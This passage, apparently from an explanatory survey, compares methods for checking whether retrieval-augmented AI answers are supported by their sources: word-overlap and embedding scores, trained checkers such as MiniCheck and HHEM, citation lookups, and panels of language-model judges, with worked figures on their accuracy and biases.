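IDF(*t*) = ln[1 + (*N* − *n*ₜ + 0.5) / (*n*ₜ + 0.5)]

The sum is over the words *t* in the claim. Each word occurs *f*ₜ times in passage *d*, whose length is |*d*|, and *L* is the average passage length. The collection has *N* passages, of which *n*ₜ contain the word. The constant *k* limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and *b* controls how much the score is lowered for long passages.

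Suppose "sentenced" occurs in 10 of 1,000 passages and "in" occurs in 900. Their weights are 4.6 and 0.1, so a match on "sentenced" counts for about 43 times as much.

BM25 can find the passages most worth checking, but its scores have no fixed maximum and no natural cut-off for support. Adding passages to the collection also changes the scores, because it changes *N*, *n*ₜ and *L*. For the example claim, a report about another person's arrest on March 26 could outrank the right article, since it would match "arrested", "March" and "26".

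### Embedding similarity and BERTScore

A paraphrase can share few words with its source. An *embedding model* represents a text as a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors for the claim and the source sentence point in the same direction. Because each vector represents the whole text, a small difference such as "not" can have little effect on the result.

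*BERTScore* compares the texts word by word. Each word gets its own vector, which also depends on the words around it. For each word in the claim, the program finds the most similar word in the source, then averages these similarities:

precision = (1/|*c*|) Σₓ maxᵧ cos(**x**, **y**),

where **x** runs over the claim's words and **y** over the source's. Recall starts from the source's words instead, and the two combine into F1 as before. The word "face" can now earn partial credit for its similarity to "sentenced".

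Averaging can still give a high score to a claim that reverses the meaning of the evidence. Suppose the nine shared words in the negated claim each had a similarity of 1 and "not" had a similarity of 0. Precision would be 0.90, the same as the share of tokens found. Real values would differ because "not" also changes the vectors of the words around it, but the formula gives negation no extra weight.

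Developers sometimes combine these measures. Ding and colleagues trace an answer's sentence to its source passage by adding 0.40 times the Jaccard similarity to 0.45 times the embedding similarity, with small bonuses for containing a reference answer or citing the passage. They don't use this score to decide whether the passage supports the sentence, which could still misstate the passage it came from.

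### Rule-based checks and trained checkers

In all the checks so far, a person wrote the rule that turns text into a score. Embedding models do learn from data, but they learn which texts are similar. An entailment model or trained checker learns from labelled examples what counts as support. Ding and colleagues make the same distinction, separating word overlap, embeddings and BERTScore from models trained on entailment or grounding.

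Both kinds of check are deterministic if the weights, software and settings stay fixed. A person can read a date test and predict what it will flag, while a trained checker's standard depends on its training examples and may not suit other data. A trained checker also returns a score, so someone has to choose a threshold. Overlap and embedding scores also need a threshold to produce a yes-or-no result, whereas a date test produces one directly.

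An entailment model reads a source text (the *premise*) together with a claim (the *hypothesis*) and estimates the probabilities that the source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In the example, the source should entail "She could face 15 years in prison" and contradict the version with "not". It should neither entail nor contradict the full claim, because of the arrest date.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) explains that early checkers relied on such models because little labelled data on language-model errors existed. One early checker, SummaC, scored pairs of source and summary sentences and combined the results. A later checker, AlignScore, worked on larger chunks of text and was trained on several related tasks.

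### MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* (2024) addresses a weakness of these models, which often missed one false detail in a claim or failed to combine facts from several sentences. Its developers used OpenAI's models to write training examples that require both skills:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences, which becomes a supported example.
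4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a further check finds that the fact no longer follows, this becomes an unsupported example.

For the prison term, the two sentences might be "She is charged with fraud" and "Fraud carries a sentence of up to 15 years in prison." Removing either sentence leaves the claim unsupported. Two nearly identical documents then have opposite labels, so the model can't learn to rely on word overlap.

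The developers made further examples from real documents by removing one sentence at a time. They trained the main version, which has 770 million parameters, on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. They counted both contradiction and missing support as "unsupported".

The trained model *M* gives each pair of document and claim a score. The claim passes if

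maxⱼ *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*) > 0.5,

which means that at least one document *D*ⱼ supports it alone. A claim that draws on several documents, such as the *Lord of the Rings* total, fails unless someone joins them first. The developers report that most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

MiniCheck doesn't explain its verdicts, so if it rejected the example claim, a developer would have to split the claim to learn that the date was the problem. Its developers trained it only on English. Its main practical advantage is cost, which they put at less than 1/400 of GPT-4's on their test set. The savings matter because checking each fact in one FActScore biography against five passages takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

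### HHEM

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the search company Vectara, works similarly. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, inserts the premise and hypothesis into a fixed question about whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. It has one output for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent", and the probability of "consistent" is the score. Vectara uses 0.5 as the threshold in *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison of two versions.

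Vectara publishes the scores that HHEM-2.1-Open should return for several short test pairs. The table adds the overlap measures for four of them.

| Source | Claim | Share found | Jaccard | HHEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am in California | I am in United States | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| I am in United States | I am in California | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
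| The capital of France is Berlin | The capital of France is Paris | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

Being in California implies being in the United States, but not the reverse. HHEM's scores reflect this, while Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions and the share of tokens found is higher for the unsupported claim. HHEM also gives a low score when the fan and the celebrity swap places, though the words are the same. It correctly gives a low score to the last pair, where the claim is true but the source contradicts it.

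The first pair shows why the threshold matters. The claim passes at 0.5 but would fail at 0.7.

These scores are repeatable only within a version of the model. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a passage about the film *Boyhood* that names neither the director nor the writers, and a summary that names both. HHEM-1.0-Open scored the summary at 0.98 and HHEM-2.1 scored it at 0.26, so the upgrade changed the verdict. The base model also changed, from Microsoft's DeBERTa in the first version, described in *Cross-Encoder for Hallucination Detection*, to Google's T5 in the open version of 2.1.

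The software used to run the model can also affect its verdicts. Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)* is a conversion of the model that runs without its original Python software. Such conversions can change how a program rounds numbers, so a claim that scores very close to the threshold could get a different verdict.

A trained checker's standard of support can be hard to inspect. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, say that HHEM-2.1-Open's training data included RAGTruth's training set, but they keep other details confidential. Outsiders therefore can't fully check how closely a test dataset resembles the model's training data.

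### A multilingual scorer trained on a judge's labels

Few trained checkers cover many languages. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose OmniScore, a family of scoring models with fewer than a billion parameters, meant to complement LLM judges with repeatable scores that take little compute. They had GPT-4.1 rate about 564,000 texts in 107 languages, including answers, summaries, translations and chat replies, then trained the models to predict those ratings.

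Each model reads the text once and returns four scores from 1 to 5, for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Each score is 1 + 4σ(*z*), where *z* is the model's raw output and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference from GPT-4.1's ratings. The models therefore learn GPT-4.1's standard, including its errors, but give the same text the same scores every time.

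Alam and colleagues tested the models on 8,617 texts in six languages, each rated by two people. The best model's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.78 points on average, and 74% were within one point. But the human ratings averaged 4.33 out of 5, so a program that answered 5 every time would have a smaller average error of 0.67 points (5 − 4.33).

| Task | Average human rating | Best model's error | Error if the answer is always 5 |
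|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 4.41 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Question answering | 4.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Translation | 4.39 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 4.25 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 3.84 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

The constant answer does better on every task except paraphrases. The models may still tell good texts from bad ones, but their average error doesn't show it. A correlation with the human ratings would test this better.

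The large error on summaries may come from the training labels. GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 3.15 for faithfulness, while people gave test summaries from the same dataset an average of 4.21. The two sets differ in their texts and mix of languages, but a model that learned GPT-4.1's stricter standard would score summaries lower than people do.

The faithfulness score also has two meanings. For summaries and translations, GPT-4.1 compared the text with its source. For question answering, it had no source and was instructed to rate whether the answer was likely to be correct. OmniScore's input doesn't identify the task a text comes from, so a single score covers both meanings. Under the question-answering instructions, a true but unsupported claim would get a high faithfulness score.

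## Are deterministic checks more accurate or only more repeatable?

The aerospace study by Akarsu and colleagues provides the best evidence for deterministic checks. Its citation-scoring program gives an answer the same F1 on every run, while its two judges changed about half their verdicts on identical answers within eleven weeks.

The citation scores also stayed fairly steady when the researchers replaced the search step's embedder. Each cell below gives a system's average F1 with the old embedder, then with the new one. The columns group questions by how many links between requirements a system must follow.

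| System | One link | Two links | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.757, 0.756 | 0.712, 0.689 | 0.089, 0.195 |
| GraphRAG | 0.751, 0.745 | 0.720, 0.707 | 0.172, 0.253 |
| Agent that searches repeatedly | 0.541, 0.533 | 0.414, 0.430 | 0.175, 0.203 |
| Agent that can also follow links | 0.566, 0.547 | 0.415, 0.421 | 0.219, 0.251 |
| System that picks a method per question | 0.630, 0.651 | 0.499, 0.492 | 0.181, 0.254 |

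Plain search and GraphRAG lead on the easier questions with both embedders. On the hardest questions, the leading system changes with the embedder, but the top three under the new embedder are within 0.003 of each other. Plain search is last on these questions with both embedders.

GPT-5.4 changed 41% of its verdicts after the same embedder swap, but nearly all the answers had changed too, so this doesn't prove the program is steadier. The 41% also counts individual verdicts, while each F1 is an average over about 300 answers. Comparing averages is fairer. GPT-5.4 judged 74% of GraphRAG's one-link answers faithful with the old embedder and 52% with the new one, while GPT-4.1's share rose from 78% to 96%. GraphRAG's citation F1 on one-link questions moved by only 0.006. But some of the program's steadiness comes from its larger sample. The judges' percentages are consistent with a sample of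 only 23 answers, which would make GPT-5.4's fall a difference of five answers.

The program's score also depends on what it counts. GraphRAG drops from best or tied for best to worst if the program scores everything retrieved instead of what the answers cite. With the old embedder, GraphRAG's F1 would fall from 0.55 to about 0.20. The program makes no error in either case, but scoring everything retrieved measures the search step, while scoring what the answers cite measures the answer.

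A reference list can also favour one system. In the Wikipedia test, GraphRAG followed links that connected only paragraphs on the reference list, so they led it straight to the right sources. Akarsu and colleagues therefore added links to irrelevant paragraphs. GraphRAG's F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.09, but GraphRAG still beat plain search on every group of questions.

### Eight scorers against human labels

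Citation F1 measures whether an answer cites the right documents, not whether those documents support its claims. Ding and colleagues compared eight scorers of support with human labels. Four of the scorers measure similarity: Jaccard word overlap, two embedding models (MiniLM and MPNet) and a blend of Jaccard and MiniLM. The others are BERTScore, MiniCheck and two entailment models, one trained on the general dataset MNLI and one on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The labels cover 1,610 claims from the four sources in AttributionBench and 2,150 from HAGRID, a separate dataset of long answers with citations.

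The researchers measured accuracy with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one supported and one unsupported claim at random, with scores *s*⁺ and *s*⁻. Then

AUROC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻),

the probability that the supported claim gets the higher score, with ties counting half. A perfect scorer gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The formula contains no threshold, so a scorer with a high AUROC can still report a badly wrong unsupported-claim rate if someone sets its cut-off in the wrong place.

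| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 | 0.793 |
| MNLI model | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | 0.800 |
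| FEVER model | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

The MNLI model is the best scorer on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but it is barely better than guessing on LFQA, which has long answers. Of the 28 pairs of scorers, 23 change order between the two datasets, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.64. Scorers that rank high on AttributedQA therefore tend to rank low on LFQA, so AttributedQA results are a poor basis for choosing a scorer for LFQA.

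Long evidence may partly explain the MNLI model's collapse on LFQA. The evidence there averages 321 words, compared with 103 in AttributedQA, and entailment models often struggle when the support is spread over many sentences. Doubling the amount of text the model could read didn't help. The model does best of all on HAGRID, where the answers are long but the cited quotes are short, so long answers alone aren't the cause. Evidence length doesn't explain everything either, because with evidence of 89 to 180 words, the model scored 0.93 on AttributedQA but 0.60 on ExpertQA, where all eight scorers did badly. MiniCheck, another trained model, scored 0.85 on LFQA, so the collapse isn't a failure of trained models in general.

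A developer without labels for their own data has to choose a scorer by its results on other datasets. *Regret* is the best scorer's AUROC on the new dataset minus the chosen scorer's. Ding and colleagues tested the obvious rule of picking the scorer with the best average on three of the AttributionBench sources and using it on the fourth. The choices and regrets below follow from the scores in the table above.

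| New dataset | Scorer chosen from the other three | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | MNLI model | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The rule's average regret is 0.172. Always using the MNLI model, despite its collapse, would have given an average regret of only 0.112. Four datasets is a small sample, and one of them accounts for more than half of the total regret. Still, the rule's average regret would be about 0.12 even if the MNLI model had been left out.

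Always using MiniCheck has an average regret of 0.044. That figure benefits from hindsight, because only the results from all four datasets show that MiniCheck was the best single choice. But MiniCheck was also within 0.01 of the best scorer on HAGRID, and its average regret was 0.026 over 17 datasets with human labels, although it came first on only six. It is a reasonable default for a developer who has no labels, but on one of the 17 datasets it was 0.10 behind the best scorer.

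Ding and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to score 120 claims from each AttributionBench source. Its AUROC was 0.92 on AttributedQA, 0.88 on LFQA, 0.79 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.73 on ExpertQA, all well above the 0.5 expected by chance. However, 15% of the claims got no usable score, for reasons the researchers didn't record. Giving those claims a neutral 0.5 lowers the judge's average from 0.83 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for MiniCheck on the full datasets. The remaining lead comes entirely from ExpertQA, since with this adjustment both average 0.84 on the other three sources. The judge might have done better with full evidence, because the researchers cut each text to 1,500 characters, less than a typical LFQA passage. It also cost about 100 times as much as the other scorers.

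All these results concern individual claims. Ding and colleagues did not test whether changing the scorer would reverse a comparison between two RAG systems.

### When the reference data are incomplete

In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) found that the result of looking up whether a cited law exists can depend almost entirely on the reference data. Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked whether each statute article they cited appeared in a database of articles that court decisions cite. Any article missing from the database counted as invented.

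Ovcharov scored the same 400 answers against two versions of the database, both built from the same court register. The first held about 467,000 citation records, and the second, built ten weeks later, held 331 million. The rates below are the average share of an answer's citations that were missing from each version.

| Model | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
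| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The lower rates are much closer to the truth. Ovcharov took 54 articles that the first database had flagged and checked them against a separate register of legislation. All 54 were real. These articles came from a fifth system that Ovcharov left out of the comparison, but the second database contained all but four of the 1,177 different articles that the five systems cited, so nearly all the other flags were false as well. Of the four missing articles, two had numbers beyond the end of their legal code, and one was real but no court decision cited it. The fourth may be a repealed article, but Ovcharov couldn't tell.

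Rarely cited articles are the most likely to be missing from a small database. If a database keeps each record with probability *r*, an article with *k* records in the full collection appears in it with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ.

The first database held roughly 0.15% of the records. At that rate, an article with 1,000 records has about a 78% chance of appearing in it, and one with 100 records has about a 14% chance. Ovcharov predicted the four models' scores against the first database using only this calculation and the number of records, with no information about which models were more accurate. The average error was 1.8 points.

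The ranking was no more informative than the rates. Haiku came first with the first database and Nova Pro with the second, but no two models differed reliably with either database. Haiku's lead also depended on averaging over answers. Pooling all the citations in the published counts instead gives Haiku the highest rate of missing articles, 27%, compared with 21% to 23% for the others. With a small database, the check mostly finds records missing from the database, while with a large one it finds too few invented articles for 100 questions to separate the models.

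Ovcharov excluded the fifth system because it searched the same court decisions that supplied the database. It could score well by citing articles that appeared in both. Nobody can repeat the first measurement, because an update overwrote the first database. The lookup program is deterministic, but its results are repeatable only if someone keeps a copy of the data.

### Long answers and ROUGE

Word overlap can mislead researchers even when they use it only to label test data. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that use signs of a model's uncertainty to predict which of its answers are wrong. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and they often label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L F1 with a short reference answer is below 0.3. These labels concern correctness rather than support from a source, but the problem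 with length applies to both.

If the reference has three words and a correct 18-word answer contains all of them, the answer's F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 18) = 0.29, so it counts as wrong. In the experiments by Janiak and colleagues, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the cut-off, whether or not they were correct.

When the researchers replaced the ROUGE labels with verdicts from GPT-4o Mini, many detectors scored worse. Perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell the most. Its AUROC dropped from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral 7B's answers to one set of questions. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the fall by the new score, but the drop is 31% relative to the original score. Some detectors scored better with the judge's labels, and scores usually changed less on Llama's answers.

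ROUGE labels make some detectors look more accurate than they are, because both the labels and the detectors' scores depend on answer length. Scores from one detector, Eigenscore, had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with answer length, so it tended to flag the long answers that ROUGE had labelled wrong. Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences within answers, which adds no information. After four repetitions, AUROC measured against ROUGE labels rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on the same questions.

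Three people then labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 96% of the wrong ones, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge flagged. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on ordinary data. On the full datasets, treating the judge's labels as correct, ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, higher than BERTScore and the three other metrics tested. ROUGE therefore ranked these answers fairly well, but with a cut-off of 0.3 it was a poor way to count the wrong ones.

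### A judge and a word match with the same human labels

Gupta and Gupta (2026) tested a simpler word match in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They trained small models to follow the text in a prompt when it contradicts what the models learned earlier. If the prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, the model should answer "Rome". A program recorded whether each output contained the prompt's answer, the remembered answer, both or neither. A judge, Qwen2.5-14B, used the same four labels but based them on which answer the output settled on.

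One of the authors labelled 100 outputs without seeing either result. By design, the program and the judge disagreed on 60 of them.

| Outputs | Number | Person agreed with judge | Person agreed with program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and program agreed | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| Judge and program disagreed | 60 | 39 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 53 |

The totals of 78% and 53% understate how well both methods do on ordinary outputs. In the full pool of 400, the judge and the program agreed on about 65%. If the person's choices were similar across the pool, the judge would still match a human label more often than the program, about 86% of the time compared with 72%. These estimates rest on one person's labels.

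The program often failed when a model gave one answer, then rambled on and mentioned the other. It also counted outputs that named the prompt's answer without committing to it. The judge wrongly rejected outputs that opened with a clear answer and then drifted.

Despite these errors, both methods showed that training on pairs of better and worse answers made models follow the prompt more often. The size of the gain is less certain, because errors that affect the before and after scores unevenly can distort it. On ConFiQA, one of the test datasets, the judge and the program agreed on 80% of outputs before this training and only 58% after it.

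### When agreement with a judge means something

In the sample labelled by Gupta and Gupta, a person confirmed 39 of the 40 labels on which the deterministic check and the language-model judge agreed. This suggests that a deterministic check can make a judge's result more believable, but how much depends on whether the two methods make the same mistakes.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported. The strict judge flags 95 of the unsupported claims and 380 of the supported ones, so 20% of its flags are right. We can add a hypothetical check for missing dates and numbers that flags 30% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones.

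| How the check's false flags fall | Unsupported claims both flag | Supported claims both flag | Shared flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the judge's | about 29 | 19 | 60% |
| Always on claims the judge also wrongly flags | about 29 | 95 | 23% |

If the two methods' errors are independent, counting only the claims that both methods flag triples the share of flags that are correct. The share barely rises if both methods make the same errors. That could happen if both rejected any figure that the source doesn't state, such as an age calculated from two dates.

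Comparisons between systems have the same weakness. If a developer makes a system copy more sentences from its sources, word overlap rises and the judge accepts more claims, even if the answers become less relevant. Deleting text can also improve both scores. In the repair study by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the method that removed the most text got the lowest unsupported rate from every judge. A program that counted answers with at least one date missing from the sources would also tend to favour that method. A better second measure would be the share of needed facts that remain in the answer, because deletion can lower that share but never raise it.

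Methods that work differently are more likely to expose each other's mistakes. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compares a rule-based verifier with a judge and methods that check a model's repeated answers for disagreement. For formation energies, a property of chemical compounds, checking repeated answers caught 67% of wrong claims and the rule-based verifier caught 31%. The verifier did best on properties that its software could extract reliably from the text.

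A second language model may add less. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 AttributionBench claims. The models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Some human labels may be wrong, but the models' agreement with each other can't show that on its own.

Two methods can also agree on nearly every item and still report different rates. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI work on websites, a set of fixed rules and a judge agreed on 97.7% of 555 results. The judge accepted all 34 results that passed the rules, plus 13 that failed them, so the pass rate was 6.1% by the rules and 8.5% by the judge. According to the paper, fixed rules don't make the whole measurement repeatable, because the browser that supplies their input can load a page differently each time.

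Developers who combine the two methods also need to decide what happens when they disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a rejection by a deterministic check should override a judge's approval, but never the reverse. This catches more errors and also adds false flags. If the date check above were combined in this way with the lenient judge from earlier, which catches 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 2% of supported ones, independent errors would give

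catch rate = 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%

false-flag rate = 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%.

If the true unsupported-claim rate were 5%, the rule would raise the reported rate from 4.9% to 10.2%. The rule is useful for stopping bad answers from reaching users, but it would make this estimate much less accurate.

### Dividing the work between rules and a judge

Developers can use deterministic checks for some questions and a language-model judge for others, depending on which suits the question. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems investigate 750 questions about hospital patients, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. They used rules for anything a program could look up and a judge, GPT-5.5, for questions of meaning.

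| Question | Method | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system retrieve the records it cites? | Rule | 98.5–100% |
| Does the cited evidence support the claim? | Judge | 86.9–97.1% |
| Did the system search the required record sources? | Rule | 68.9–90.0% |
| Does the report cover the required findings? | Judge | 60.4–84.3% |
| Do policy citations point to real passages? | Rule | 95.4–100% |
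| Does the report cite all the policies that apply? | Rule | 40.7–70.3% |

The systems almost never cited a record they hadn't retrieved, so checking for this doesn't distinguish between them. Their rates of unsupported claims varied much more, from 3% to 13%. The judge failed most of these claims because it couldn't verify them from the cited evidence, not because it found them contradicted.

Some of the rules separate the systems as well as the judge does. The program that checks for applicable policies can do this because clinical experts had already listed the policies each type of case required. Writing those lists takes expert time, but anyone can then use them to score a new system without a judge.

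The five systems with the highest support scores all use GPT models, as does the judge. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the differences in score to the software that runs each model, because systems that share this software have similar scores. A judge that favoured its own family of models could produce the same pattern. The rule-based check on cited records can't have this bias, and it also ranks the two Claude systems last, at 98.5% and 98.8%. But the GPT systems lead them by only about one point on that check, compared with about nine in the judge's scores.

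## Can panels of judges or human labels correct the error?

A developer who suspects that a judge favours its own family of models can add judges from other companies and average their scores. Google's public leaderboard FACTS Grounding does this.

### Averaging judges from different companies

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models on 1,719 requests, each with a document that the answer had to rely on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every answer as a whole, and a single unsupported claim made it fail. A model's score was the share of its answers that a judge accepted, averaged over the three judges. Answers also failed if all three judges considered them too vague to meet the request, because an evasive answer could otherwise score well.

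The researchers tested seven prompts for each judge on about 400 answers that people had labelled. The prompt mattered a great deal. GPT-4o caught 2% of the unsupported answers with one prompt and 82% with another. Raw accuracy hid this, because most of the answers were supported. With one prompt GPT-4o was right on 85% of the answers while catching only 4 of the 62 unsupported ones. Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose prompts by macro-F1, which gives the supported and unsupported classes equal weight. These are the operating points with the chosen prompts, converted from the published error rates:

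| Judge | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 17% | 25% |
| Average of the three | 55% | 11% | 18% |

By the human labels, about 15% of these answers were unsupported. (The paper gives 13% of 402 answers, but its error rates fit 62 of 406.)

The last row follows from the measured-rate formula. Averaging several judges' measured rates gives the same result as using one judge with their average catch rate and average false-flag rate. A panel keeps a developer from picking the strictest or most lenient judge by chance, but it still has an operating point and its score is biased. If 5% of answers were unsupported, this panel's measured rate would be about 13%.

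Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Some of that gap could exist because their outputs were better. Comparing only the three models that were both judges and contestants largely removes this problem, because every judge scored all three. In the published scores, that comparison shows an advantage of about 2 points for a judge's own answers. The panel reduces the advantage to less than a point, since a model's own judge supplies only a third of its score, but models from companies with no judge on the panel don't get this advantage.

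Differences in strictness between judges affect these scores far more than self-preference does. GPT-4o scored the same answers 9 to 24 points lower than Gemini did. The Claude judge ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on the public half of the requests but fourth on the private half.

For version 2 of the benchmark, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) replaced the three judges with two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They chose these by macro-F1 on 320 newly labelled answers and report no new figure for self-preference. The published results imply catch rates of 49% and 68% and false-flag rates of 17% and 27%. If the average false-flag rate of 22% held on the leaderboard, a system that never wrote an unsupported answer would score about 78%. The highest grounding score in the paper is 74.2%, so false flags may account for some of the apparent room for improvement.

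The original judges did much worse on the new test answers, possibly because the faults in them were subtler. With the older prompt, they caught between 15% and 29% of the unsupported answers, compared with 44% to 68% a year earlier. The operating points measured in 2024 would therefore have been badly wrong in 2025.

Adding judges also costs money, and a panel isn't always necessary. In another part of the benchmark, which compares short answers with a reference answer, Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked the systems in the same order as a panel of three models. Matching a short answer to a reference is easier than checking a long answer against a document, so this result may not hold for grounding.

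### When the judges make the same mistakes

A panel can also vote on each answer. Voting can improve individual verdicts, but only if the judges tend to be wrong on different items.

Yang and colleagues tested this by sampling the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict on which of two answers was better. Their model of the vote gives each item its own probability *r* of a correct verdict. If the judge's overall accuracy is *a* and the correlation between its errors is ρ, then

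*r* ~ Beta(*as*, (1 − *a*)*s*), with *s* = 1/ρ − 1,

and the jury is right when more than half of its *K* votes are. When ρ is near 1, almost every item is one that the judge nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so asking again changes little. The table applies the formula to an imaginary judge that is right 80% of the time.

| Error correlation | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
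|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

On LLMBar, the dataset with wrong answers designed to look attractive, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The formula predicted the juries' accuracy to within 2 points, whereas predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by about 8 points.

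The main example is Qwen3 1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd choice, because a judge that is wrong more often than right would get worse with independent votes, falling to about 43% with five. The small rise therefore doesn't show how much of the gain from extra votes a good judge would lose to correlation. The formula's close fit across all the juries is better evidence.

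Juries made of different models also performed worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. The models had the same prompt, and the same items may be hard for all of them. However, these were all preference tasks, and errors in judging whether evidence supports a claim could be more or less correlated.

Goo and colleagues, whose checkers disagreed about which citations to flag, object to juries for another reason. They argue, without having tested a jury, that a consensus of judges has no anchor in truth because it combines several arbitrary thresholds into another one. They are right to the extent that, without human labels, nobody knows a jury's catch rate or false-flag rate any better than a single judge's. But a jury can still be more accurate. Suppose three judges have catch rates of 90%, 60% and 50% and false-flag rates of 25%, 10% and 5%. If their errors were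 independent, their majority verdict would catch 75% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag only 4% of supported ones. The jury would do better than the second and third judges on both measures, and it would catch somewhat fewer unsupported claims than the first judge but raise far fewer false flags.

Human labels can also help decide which judges to use for each item. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li and colleagues built Jury-on-Demand, a system with ten judges. For each judge, they trained a small model to predict from features of the text, such as its length, vocabulary and topic, whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. For each new item, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability.

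The table shows how closely each method's RAG groundedness scores matched the order of the human scores, measured by Kendall's tau and averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.63 |
| All ten with fixed weights learned from human labels | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

The simple average did worse than the best single judge. Most of the improvement over the average came from using labels to weight the judges, and choosing a different jury for each item added 0.03. The jury still judged long answers poorly, as the individual judges did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, gave too many long answers the top score.

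Li and colleagues trained and tested the system on items from the same datasets. Only some of the learned patterns carried over to new domains. Kendall's tau also ignores how high the scores are overall, so a jury that scored every answer too high could get an equally good tau. The researchers tried to correct the judges' scores for leniency and strictness separately, but in some cases this made the bias worse.

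### Showing the judge labelled answers

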